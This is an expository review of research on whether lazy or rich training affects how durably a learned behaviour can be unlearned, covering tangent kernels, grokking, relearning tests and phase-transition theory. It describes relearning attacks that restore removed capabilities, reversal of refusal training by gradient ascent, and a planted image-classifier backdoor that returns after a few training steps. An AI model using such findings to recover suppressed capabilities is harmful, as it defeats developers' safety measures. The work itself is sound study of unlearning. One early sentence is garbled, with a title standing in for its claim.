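# Training regime and how removable a learned behaviour is in neural networks

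## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the outputs suit a task. Developers sometimes want to remove something a network has learned, such as a private record, a copyrighted text, a dangerous skill or a habit of answering harmful requests. Several techniques need little computation to make such a behaviour disappear from a network's outputs, but brief further training often brings it back. How quickly it returns varies between networks. The difference may depend on whether the network first learned the behaviour by recombining internal features it already had or by building new ones.

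Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, give a clear example of two networks that match in their outputs but differ in how quickly they relearn a removed skill. They trained one language model on equal parts English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model and a randomly initialised network of the same design to imitate the oracle's outputs until almost no disagreement remained. Judged by outputs, neither knew more Korean than the oracle. When all three were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the network that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. They found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

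Only one of the two imitators had ever learned Korean, so the gap between them is easy to explain: its weights still carried something that its outputs no longer showed. A harder comparison sets side by side two networks that both learned the behaviour, equally well, through different kinds of training. If one unlearning method silences both and one of them recovers sooner, something about the original training has to account for it. Training history can certainly leave lasting internal differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* reports that *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026)

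 is, as the title has it, what follows when networks with different histories go through the same later training: their accuracy became similar, while a similarity measure still separated their deeper layers after 50,000 updates.

### Lazy and rich training

Training begins at some set of weights θ0. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ. Close to θ0, every smooth network is approximately linear in its weights:

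f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) gives how strongly the output on x responds to a small change in each weight. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls training lazy when the network stays close to this linear version of itself throughout. A lazy network can still fit complicated functions of x, but its internal features, the patterns its hidden neurons respond to, hardly change. Training in effect only chooses how to combine them. In rich training, or feature learning, the weights move far enough to change the gradients, and hidden neurons come to respond to patterns that suit the task.

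The inner products of these gradients form the tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(x′; θ0). A training step of size η on the squared error ½(f(x) − y)², for one example x with target y, changes the weights by −η(f(x) − y)∇f(x). To first order, the output on another input x′ then changes by −η(f(x) − y)K(x, x′), so training on x affects the output on x′ in proportion to the kernel entry they share, and not at all if that entry is zero. A lazy network keeps nearly the same kernel throughout training, which makes the course of its training unusually easy to calculate. In unlearning, a step that lowers the output on one input also changes the output on every input that shares a large kernel entry with it.

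The scale of a network's output determines which training regime it enters. If the output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount, and the gradient barely changes over that distance. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights of a network whose output starts at zero move a distance of order 1/α and deviate from the linearised path by order 1/α². *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to match a "teacher" network of three. The weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions when α = 0.1, but they hardly move when α = 30, even though the error still falls.

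*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) lists larger initial weights, smaller target labels and greater width as other ways to make training lazy. Width has this effect only under some parameterisations, which are rules for how initial weights and outputs scale with the number of neurons. Very wide networks become lazy if the final layer shrinks as one over the square root of the width, but they keep learning features if it shrinks as one over the width. Many papers therefore represent the choice with one number for richness, the degree to which internal representations change. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) divides the network's output by a number γ, where values near zero give lazy training and γ = 1 gives a standard rich setting.

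The "exclusive or" task, in which a network must detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, illustrates the contrast. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, show that with large initial weights, the connections into the hidden layer stay near their random starting values, and almost all learning happens in the connections from the hidden layer to the output (the readout). With small initial weights, the network is rich: the weights into the hidden neurons align with the four possible input combinations, and learning is much slower.

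Most real networks fall between the extremes, and some enter a mixed phase in which a few neurons specialise while the rest stay close to random. Rich training also takes more than one form. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) varied the output scale in image classifiers and found distinct stages and strategies of feature learning that the two labels don't distinguish. Each label describes a training run and its starting point, so the same model can be rich in one run and lazy in another. A language model may learn its features richly in pretraining, its long first training on general text, and then change little inside during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts it to a purpose. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear.

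### Grokking and modular addition

Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it on small artificial datasets, where accuracy on unseen examples eventually rose from chance to perfect. Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a transition from lazy to rich training. In their account, the network first fits the examples using its initial features, which generalise badly, and only later learns features that generalise. Changing only the output scale lengthened or eliminated the delay in their experiments. Earlier accounts attributed grokking to weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, but Kumar and colleagues observed it without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives weight decay a smaller role, in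 which it triggers or speeds up the transition. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Grokking is useful for studying removal because a single run provides networks from before and after the change of regime, with the same architecture and data. However, the later network has also trained for much longer, so the regime is not the only difference between them.

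The standard task for such experiments is modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where nine plus five is two. The network receives two numbers a and b as bare symbols and must give the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed p. With p = 113, a common choice, there are 12,769 possible questions. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It can memorise the training answers or find the rule, and researchers can tell which it has done because they know the rule's internal form, a computation with waves of a few frequencies. The two solutions can also coexist. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the components that carry the rule appear before test performance jumps, and the jump comes as the network removes the memorised solution that had been interfering with the rule.

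### Localised and diffuse

A behaviour is localised if few components carry it and diffuse if many do. The participation ratio puts a number on this. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the non-negative contributions of n components; then

PR = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / [n(a₁² + … + aₙ²)]

With four neurons, the ratio is at its minimum of 1/4 when one neuron produces the whole behaviour, as in (1, 0, 0, 0), and is 1 when all four contribute equally. Contributions of (3, 1, 0, 0) give 16/40, or 0.4, so the behaviour occupies the equivalent of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 neurons.

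The answer depends on what one counts as a component. If the behaviour corresponds to the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) in the space of the four neurons' activity, and the squared entries are the contributions, each neuron contributes a quarter and the ratio is 1. If we describe the same network using new axes, the first of which points along that direction, the behaviour has coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0) and the ratio drops to 1/4.

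Similarly, earlier work on modular multiplication found that trained networks use waves of all frequencies, which suggested a diffuse and untidy algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that impression to measuring frequencies over the numbers themselves. For a prime p, every non-zero remainder is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. With p = 7, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third in that list, so their product is the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When one measures frequencies over these exponents instead, the network's representation is sparse and its neurons fall into groups by frequency.

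A low participation ratio means little unless the description was fixed beforehand, because any single direction looks localised along an axis drawn through it. The description must also be one that an intervention can use. Pruning acts on neurons or weights, so it gains nothing from a behaviour that is compact only in frequency. A component can also be large without the behaviour depending on it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests dependence by intervention. It ranks the input frequencies of a modular-addition network by their power in the first-layer weights, keeps or removes the leading ones, and compares the resulting accuracy with that from randomly drawn frequencies. Two networks both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one spread its dependence over more of them than the other.

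### Removing a behaviour and testing the removal

Unlearning changes a trained network so that it no longer shows the influence of a forget set, the data or knowledge to remove, but still performs well on a retain set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an approximation problem. If p* is the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set, the aim is to find a distribution p that minimises the distance D(p, p*), without the compute that retraining requires. The simplest method, gradient ascent, updates the network to increase its loss on the forget set, and most variants add a term that preserves performance on the retain set. In work on dangerous capabilities, the two sets are often samples of unwanted and wanted behaviour, which need not come from the original training data.

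Knowledge editing has a narrower aim, which is to replace one association, such as the city a language model names as a country's capital, while leaving neighbouring facts alone. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to decline harmful requests or to behave well in other ways, usually without trying to delete the knowledge behind the unwanted answer. Ren and colleagues separate methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress it, and place refusal training in the second group. But they review evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge suppress it in practice.

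Outputs alone cannot show which of the two has happened. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves this by construction. Any network that appears to have forgotten can be given all the features of the original network in its hidden layer, connected to the output with weights of zero. Its outputs stay the same, but the original features remain in the network, where later training can reconnect them.

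A relearning test looks for such remains by training the network briefly on the forget set, or on similar material, and recording how fast the behaviour returns. When an adversary does this to recover a capability, researchers call it a relearning attack. The amount by which relearning is faster than first learning is called the savings, an idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of the 1880s. *Lost but not erased* (2026) measured savings in speech models that had learned German and then lost it through training on another language. When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models without the early German. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had first learned a third language, so early training on an additional language does not by itself explain the advantage.

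Without a control of this kind, the speed of return is hard to interpret, because a capable network may learn almost anything quickly. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with generators retrained from scratch, with a single attack run for each. The unlearned models all regained more of the forgotten class than the retrained control on photographs of faces, but less on handwritten digits. A slow return is also ambiguous. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) shows that the delay depends on both how badly the network currently performs on the forget set and how difficult it is to optimise from that point. A network that performs worse after unlearning therefore has more performance to regain, even if all of the old structure survives.

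### Four outcomes

Claims that a behaviour is "easy to remove" can refer to four different outcomes.

Ease of suppression is the amount of unlearning needed to bring a behaviour below a chosen level in the outputs. It varies with training history even when the data are the same. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language models on four datasets in different orders. They then applied the same unlearning to the safety data, which had taught the models to refuse. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 7.2 to 14.9 when other training followed the safety data, but by only 2.9 when the safety data came last.

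Collateral damage is the loss of performance on anything the network was meant to keep. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, measure it by accuracy on the retain set and on unseen test data. They also measure accuracy on the forget set, which should fall. A method that destroys the whole network would suppress the target behaviour completely, so a measure of suppression means little without a measure of collateral damage, and vice versa.

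A relearning test measures how quickly a behaviour returns, and it requires training on the forgotten material or something close to it. A behaviour may also fade without deliberate removal, as the network trains on unrelated material. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this process by training a model on an artificial grammar and then on sentences that used only half of its rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules, but its internal representations of them lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps. The time until the model stopped using the rules scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, while the time until it lost the representations scaled with the inverse square, which suggests two separate processes.

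Continued training can even bring a behaviour back. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on biographies of new people whose facts resembled those in only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. Someone who measured recall only at its lowest point would have concluded that those facts were lost.

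### The hypothesis

The proposal that connects training regime to lasting removal has three steps. The regime determines where a network stores a behaviour, the location determines how easily one can remove the behaviour without other damage, and the ease of removal predicts whether the behaviour returns when training resumes. In its most optimistic form, rich training concentrates a behaviour in a few specialised components, an unlearning method removes them cleanly, and little remains from which to rebuild the behaviour. Lazy training would instead leave small traces across the whole network, and any method would miss some of them.

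Each link can fail while the other two hold. In the "exclusive or" example, the link from regime to location depends on how localisation is measured. The lazy network is the more localised of the two when measured by layer, because nearly all its learning is in the readout, but the more diffuse when measured by how specialised individual hidden neurons are.

A behaviour's location may also be a poor guide to how easily it can be removed, since a compact mechanism can serve many purposes at once. A network that computes modular addition with a few frequencies uses them for every sum, so deleting a frequency is simple but cannot remove the answer to one sum without affecting others. Ease of removal then depends on how much of the mechanism the forget set and the retain set share, which a participation ratio computed on the forgotten behaviour alone does not measure.

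Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a behaviour can be easy to remove and still return quickly. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier, a hidden rule that makes it give a chosen answer when a picture contains a small trigger. Knowing only a tenth of the poisoned training images, they edited one layer and cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Between one and ten steps of further training restored the backdoor. In one test, a single step on 120 clean and eight poisoned images was enough, while the same step had almost no effect on a model that had never had the backdoor.

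The training regime could also affect how quickly a removed behaviour returns, independently of where the behaviour is located in the network. In the "exclusive or" task, the lazy network learned faster from the start, so it might also relearn faster, even after a perfect removal. A fair comparison therefore needs a control network for each regime that trained in the same way but never learned the behaviour.

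## How many neurons carry what is learned in each regime

The hypothesis starts from the claim that the training regime determines how many parts of a network carry a behaviour. In the fully lazy limit, no hidden neuron specialises, and the network's output combines small contributions from all of them. Rich training is harder to describe because each neuron that changes also alters what remains for the others to learn. Several theorists have treated the problem as a phase transition, like vapour condensing into water, and their models predict different numbers of specialised neurons.

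### Three phases in a two-layer network

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) studied a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons. The target function depends only on the input's component along one direction, w*, and is the sum of a linear term and a cubic correction. Each neuron has an input weight vector, w, and the dot product m = w·w* measures how far the neuron has aligned with the task. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter, a number that distinguishes one phase from another. A neuron with m near 0 has no special sensitivity to w*, while one with m near 1 or −1 has specialised in it.

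They trained the networks with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. At this equilibrium, and in a limit of large networks, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from one shared distribution. The probability of an overlap m is proportional to e^(−S(m)), where

S(m) = d [ m²/(2σw²) − (2u/π) q (b − 2cq)² ], with q = m²/(1 + 2σw² + 2m²)

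The term m²/(2σw²) is the weight-decay penalty on large weights, and σw² is the spread the weights would have without any data. The subtracted term comes from the data, and u sets its strength. It is large when a neuron with overlap m would help correct the network's remaining errors, which are b in the linear part of the target and c in the cubic part. Because d multiplies the whole expression, nearly all neurons have values of m close to the lowest points of S. With 150 inputs, a value of m at which the bracket is 0.1 higher is about three million times less probable.

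When u is small, S has one lowest point, at m = 0, and all neurons fluctuate around zero overlap. Such a network need not be strictly lazy, because the fluctuations can grow along the task's direction. The hidden layer as a whole then represents the task better, although no single neuron stands out. Rubin and colleagues call this Gaussian feature learning.

At a critical value of u, about 30.2 for the cubic term studied, two more valleys near m = 1 and m = −1 become as deep as the one at zero, and the mixed phase begins. A finite fraction of the neurons sits in the outer valleys while the rest still fluctuate around zero. Only some neurons switch because those that specialise reduce the errors b and c, which weakens the pull on the rest. Similarly, compressing vapour raises its pressure until droplets form and relieve the pressure, so vapour and liquid coexist. If u continues to rise, the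 outer valleys eventually become deeper than the one at zero, and every neuron specialises.

The strength of the pull depends on the training set-up:

u = n²σa²/(σ⁴dN)

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² the noise level and σa² the scale of the readout weights. With everything else fixed, doubling the data or halving σ² makes u four times as large, while doubling the width halves it. Rubin and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 networks with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. For those values u reaches 30.2 at σ² = 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic term at about that noise level. A network with fixed random features would have needed roughly half a million examples to learn the cubic term.

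They also applied the theory to modular addition, with one order parameter for each frequency in a neuron's input weights. For a network of 1,000 neurons and p = 401, they calculated that the mixed phase would begin as σ² fell to about 0.227 and end at about 0.175, with the error shrinking by 30% in between. The specialised neurons have wave-shaped weights, like those in networks other researchers have trained on the task. However, the calculation treats all non-zero frequencies as equivalent, so it doesn't explain why a network would end up using a particular few. It also relies on an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to keep the mathematics tractable, although an approximate analysis with a more natural penalty gave similar results.

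### What an equilibrium theory leaves out

An equilibrium does not depend on where training started, so in this theory the scale of the initial weights has no lasting effect, although it can decide whether an ordinary training run is lazy or rich. The theory also does not predict how long a network takes to reach equilibrium or which solutions it passes through on the way. Practical training usually stops well before the weights become independent of their initial values.

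The calculations also replace the training set with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error that defines grokking. Rubin and colleagues checked separately that the transition still occurs with limited data. They trained 50 networks at each of several widths on 600 examples for seven million passes through the data. As the width decreased from 2,800 to 700, the two outer valleys appeared and deepened, and in the narrowest networks the test error dropped sharply long after training began.

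In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) separate the question of which solution has the statistical advantage from the question of when training moves to it. For the first question, they use the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as less extra error is allowed. Among solutions that fit about equally well, equilibrium training with enough data spends most of its time near those with a small coefficient.

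For a two-layer network with squared activations, d inputs and p outputs, the coefficient of a generic solution with K distinct active neurons is K(d + p − 1)/2, up to a ceiling. For modular addition with p = 113 and 226 inputs, each additional distinct neuron adds 169. Solutions with fewer distinct neurons are therefore favoured at equal training error, although algebraic relations between neurons can change the count. The formula doesn't predict when a network will find such a solution. Cullen and colleagues study the timing by measuring the coefficient during training.

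### Nine neurons out of 512

On a different task, far fewer neurons specialised. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained two-layer networks with noisy gradient descent on a parity task, in which the answer is the product of four particular inputs out of 35, each either +1 or −1. With 100 training examples, the neurons remained unspecialised. Beyond a critical number of examples, only nine of the 512 hidden neurons in one network became strongly correlated with the target. Those nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31, while most of the other neurons stayed near their starting state.

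Göring and colleagues explain this by self-reinforcing selection. All neurons receive the same error signal from the output, but the size of each neuron's update also depends on how well it already matches the task. A neuron that happens to start with a better match changes more, which improves its match further. As it improves, the shared error shrinks, leaving less for the other neurons to learn from. Weight decay then dominates their updates and keeps their weights small. A few neurons that start with a slightly better match can therefore end up carrying the whole task.

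A plain mean-field theory misses this competition because it replaces each neuron's influence with the average over all neurons. Every neuron then follows the same distribution, and one neuron's failure to specialise cannot help another. Göring and colleagues found that such a theory roughly predicts when feature learning begins, but greatly underestimates how fast the test error falls afterwards. In the theory, all neurons align weakly with the target, whereas in the trained networks a few align strongly.

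A minority of neurons can specialise even when all the neurons are independent. In the mixed phase that Rubin and colleagues describe, independent neurons share a distribution with several peaks, so different neurons can end up at different peaks. The size of the specialised group then depends on the average error that remains, and every neuron is equally likely to join it.

Göring and colleagues also repaired their theory without restoring the interactions. They gave each input its own adjustable weight penalty, which falls when the weights on that input grow. Growth on a relevant input therefore makes further growth easier, while the penalty on irrelevant inputs rises. The repaired theory closely matched the networks' test error across different amounts of data and noise. It also removed an unrealistic dependence on irrelevant inputs. The critical noise level falls as one over the square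 root of the total number of inputs in the plain theory, but depends only on the number of relevant inputs in the repaired one. These results support the idea that selection among inputs is important, but the theory still describes only the end state, so its success does not show that a head start among neurons starts the process. Göring and colleagues also caution that the theory may suit sparse tasks best, and they studied only two-layer networks.

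Rich training does not necessarily concentrate learning in a few neurons. If nine neurons contribute equally to the parity task and the other 503 contribute nothing, the participation ratio is 9/512, or about 0.02. If all neurons specialise equally, as in the final phase of the model by Rubin and colleagues, the ratio is 1. Gaussian feature learning is also spread across many neurons, since it improves the hidden layer without producing any specialists. However many neurons share the learning, the learned weights grow along only a few directions, which are w* in the model by Rubin and colleagues and the four relevant inputs in the parity model. Both tasks were built around a few directions, which favours this result, but they suggest that rich training concentrates what a network learns in a few directions more reliably than in a few neurons.

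### The evidence that grokking is a change of regime

Testing these predictions directly would mean varying the noise, width or output scale of many networks. Comparing one network before and after grokking is simpler, but it relies on the account of grokking as a shift from lazy to rich training, which has strong support in two-layer networks.

Kumar and colleagues identified the range of training-set sizes in which delayed generalisation, or grokking, can occur. The number of examples needed to learn a quadratic function of D inputs is proportional to D² for a network with fixed features, but to D for one that learns features. They induced grokking with training sets between these two sizes. In another experiment, they kept the inputs fixed and chose labels that were progressively harder to learn with the network's initial tangent kernel. With the easiest labels, training and test error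 fell together. The network grokked with the 70th-easiest labels and never generalised with the 100th. Grokking thus requires initial features that are poor for the task and enough data to learn better ones.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why modular addition meets the condition on initial features. Before training, a standard network treats the input symbols interchangeably, so its tangent kernel contains no information about which number follows which. The paper proves that such a network, if it stays lazy, must see at least a constant fraction of all possible questions to generalise, however large the modulus p is. Networks that keep their largest weight small can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as p grows. In experiments on two-layer networks, the tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training data, then changed drastically.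 Starting with smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy. The paper reports that simple transformers also leave the lazy regime only after overfitting.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the change is sharp. Suppose training begins with weights enlarged by a factor s and uses a small weight decay λ. At first the weights keep almost the same direction while their size shrinks in proportion to s·e^(−λt). While they remain large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a lazy one. The extra size is gone by about t = (1/λ) log s, a time that halves if λ is doubled and doubles if s is squared. Shortly before that time, the network makes the same classifications as a predictor based on its initial tangent kernel. Shortly afterwards, it moves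 to a solution that requires different features.

The theorem covers smooth networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. Lyu and colleagues also trained a network outside that class on modular addition and found that larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed generalisation, as the formula predicts. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* describes a similar sequence, in which the network converges quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one.

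A change from lazy to rich training does not always improve generalisation. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task on which the lazy solution generalised better. The network first reached perfect test accuracy and then suddenly lost much of it, which they call "misgrokking". A jump in test accuracy therefore indicates the change of regime only on tasks where learned features generalise better than the initial ones.

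### Objections from transformers

The evidence is weaker for transformers. Kumar and colleagues included a one-layer transformer in their output-scale experiments and found that reducing the scale α made grokking disappear. But they acknowledged that the effects of adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, were poorly understood. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) argue in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that the optimiser changes what this experiment measures.

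With squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by α makes the gradient grow roughly as α². Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the initial steps comparable across values of α. The transformer experiments use cross-entropy loss, for which the gradient grows roughly in proportion to α, and the AdamW optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The factor α then largely cancels without adjustment. Dividing the learning rate by α² in this setting makes the steps smaller for large α. It also weakens the weight decay, because common versions of AdamW multiply the decay by the learning rate. When α = 10, both the steps and the decay are a hundred times smaller, and either change alone can delay generalisation.

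When Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison on modular addition with the same learning rate for every α, the trend reversed, and networks with a larger output scale generalised sooner. They attribute the remaining effect to the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities that become more extreme as the scale grows. The effective rank of the final features, a measure of how many directions those features occupy, changed continuously throughout training. The speed of grokking also depended strongly on where a normalisation step was placed inside the transformer, although every version they analysed for structure arrived at a similar wave-based solution. They conclude that these transformers learn features richly from the start.

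This objection undermines the use of output scale to control laziness in transformers trained with AdamW. It does not affect the proofs for two-layer networks or the experiments that used squared error and plain gradient descent, where the learning-rate correction is appropriate. Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to modular addition with adaptive optimisers. A changing effective rank is also weaker evidence against laziness than a changing tangent kernel, since the two measure different things.

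Evidence from a wider range of networks contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which feature learning begins only when test accuracy rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tracked the hidden features and the readout separately on modular addition, a permutation task and a parity task. It judged the features by how many dimensions were needed to keep the different answers separable. Before test accuracy began its late rise, the features had already made between about 20% and 80% of their total improvement on training inputs, and between 5% and 50% on test inputs. The paper's explanation is that the features improve slowly throughout training, while the readout adapts much faster to the training examples. These results are compatible with a looser version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the network leaves the lazy regime after fitting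 the training data but needs time to build features good enough to generalise.

Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known example of grokking on images of handwritten digits, which uses initial weights more than four times their ordinary size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The features got worse before the late rise in accuracy, and final test accuracy was only about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for an older standard classifier. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. A late rise in accuracy can therefore reflect recovery from poor training conditions, so this example is weak evidence about how features normally develop.

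*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) places the change of regime even earlier. It holds that rich features already exist when memorisation ends, and treats the grokking delay as the time the network needs to move from that point to a solution that generalises. If so, a network taken from the plateau before grokking is already in the rich regime, and comparing it with a later copy would not compare two regimes.

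### Grokking as a stand-in for the regime

Any count of the components that carry the rule also depends on when the network is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) measured the effective rank of the input weights in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. In one set of runs, the rank at the moment of grokking exceeded its final value in 92% of the settings that generalised, by a median factor of 1.34, so by this measure the networks were still becoming more compact. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found the opposite trend in a different quantity, the number of dimensions of internal activity that the computation needs. In two-layer transformers, that number kept growing after grokking if weight decay stayed on but remained small if it was switched off.

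A cleaner comparison varies the regime between networks trained for the same length of time. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) did this by changing only the scale of the initial weights, keeping the architecture, data and regularisation the same. As the scale increased, the networks moved smoothly from steady learning to grokking. On modular addition, a scale of about 0.4 was the first at which the delay between fitting the training data and generalising exceeded the time needed to fit the data. Any such threshold is a convention, since the delay grows gradually.

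In two-layer networks that start with large weights and train by plain gradient descent, proofs and kernel measurements agree, so grokking is a reasonable proxy for a change from lazy to rich training. In transformers trained with AdamW, grokking shows that the network has moved from memorising answers to using a general rule, but the regime has to be measured separately, for example by how far the tangent kernel moves. If a behaviour is easier to remove from such a network after grokking, the new rule could be the reason, even if the regime did not change.

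## What theory predicts about removal and relearning

The tangent kernel determines how fast a network relearns as well as how fast it first learns, and for squared error one equation describes both. Let r be the list of residuals, the differences between a network's outputs and their targets, on the examples used for relearning. When the training steps are very small,

dr/dt = −Kr

K is the matrix of kernel entries for all pairs of those examples, and the learning rate sets the unit of time. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples. If K stays fixed, an error in that pattern keeps its shape and shrinks to e^(−λt) of its initial size after time t, where λ is the eigenvector's eigenvalue.

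### Relearning with a fixed kernel

In a lazy network, the kernel K is nearly the same before learning, after learning and after unlearning. If unlearning also returns the outputs on the relearning examples to their values before learning, relearning starts with the same residuals and nearly the same kernel as first learning, so it repeats first learning and there are no savings. The weights need not return to their starting point, because many different weights give a lazy network the same outputs on those examples. Traces of the old training can therefore survive throughout the network without speeding up relearning, contrary to the optimistic form of the hypothesis. These traces can still affect outputs on other inputs, which matters when a test involves retraining the network on part of the forgotten material and measuring its performance on the rest.

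A lazy network can show savings if the reset is incomplete. With λ = 1, an error takes 4.6 time units to shrink to 1% of its original size. If unlearning restores only half of the original error, relearning to the same level takes 3.9 units. If unlearning overshoots and raises the error to twice its original size, relearning takes 5.3 units.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the equation, so any error left over from training grows as e^(λt). The error takes 4.6/λ time units to grow from 1% of its original size to its full size, and relearning takes exactly as long to shrink it back to 1%. In this model, if the ascent stops at the original error, a behaviour that is quick to suppress is equally quick to restore, so easy suppression is a sign that the removal will not last.

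### Savings from a changed kernel

Rich training changes K, usually in a direction that suits the task. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, studied a toy model in which the features evolve to speed up learning. If the outputs start at zero, the kernel ends at

K∞ = K₀ + γyyᵀ

where K₀ is the initial kernel, y is the list of targets and γ sets the speed of feature learning. If K₀ has an eigenvalue of 1 in every direction, y has length 1 and γ = 4, then the eigenvalue along y rises to 5 and the others stay at 1. Now suppose unlearning resets the outputs but leaves this kernel in place. With the kernel held at its new value, the error shrinks to 1% in 0.92 time units, compared with 4.6 under the initial kernel. A target pattern at right angles to y would still take 4.6.

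In the toy model, first learning takes about 1.1 time units, and relearning takes about 0.54 if the kernel continues to grow. An experimenter comparing these two runs would therefore measure a twofold speedup. This is smaller than the fivefold difference above because the kernel was already growing during the first run.

A two-layer linear network shows where the savings are stored. Its output is f(x) = aᵀWx, where W holds the weights into the hidden layer and a is the readout. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, give its kernel as

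K(x, x′) = xᵀWᵀWx′ + |a|²xᵀx′

The second term treats all input directions alike, while the first can adapt to the task. Setting a to zero makes every output zero and removes the second term, but leaves the features in W.

The savings can be large when the initial weights are small. Atanasov and colleagues found that such a network aligns its kernel with the task while its outputs are still close to zero, before it starts to reduce the error. They call this silent alignment. Relearning can skip this slow early phase. If there is one relevant input direction of unit variance, the target strength is 1, and the two layers start equal in size with a product of 0.001, their equations give 5.8 time units for the output to come within 1% of the target. If unlearning sets only the readout to zero, relearning takes 2.6 time units. Part of this advantage comes from the size of W, not only its direction.

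Kernels change in practical networks, and not only in size. Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons each to separate odd from even handwritten digits. Its error fell faster than it would have with the initial kernel held fixed, even when they scaled that kernel up to the final kernel's size. Kopitkov and Indelman (2019), in *Neural Spectrum Alignment*, found that the kernel's leading eigenfunctions became more aligned with the function the network was learning. *Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) reports that classifiers built on the kernel after training were much better than those built on the initial one. The amount of change also depends on the optimiser's settings. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates left the final kernel more closely aligned with the target.

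Savings in relearning also require the new kernel to survive unlearning. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, continued training makes the first-layer weights lose their alignment with the task and returns the network to the lazy regime. A richly trained network could then lose its advantage in relearning through continued training alone.

### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

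When a richly pretrained language model stays close to linear during fine-tuning, its kernel stays fixed as it was at the pretrained weights, and that kernel may already suit the task. If the kernel's eigenvalue along the task is 5, the first fine-tuning takes 0.92 time units, and relearning after a complete reset takes the same time. Relearning is fast, but the savings are zero because a copy of the pretrained model without that fine-tuning would learn the behaviour just as quickly.

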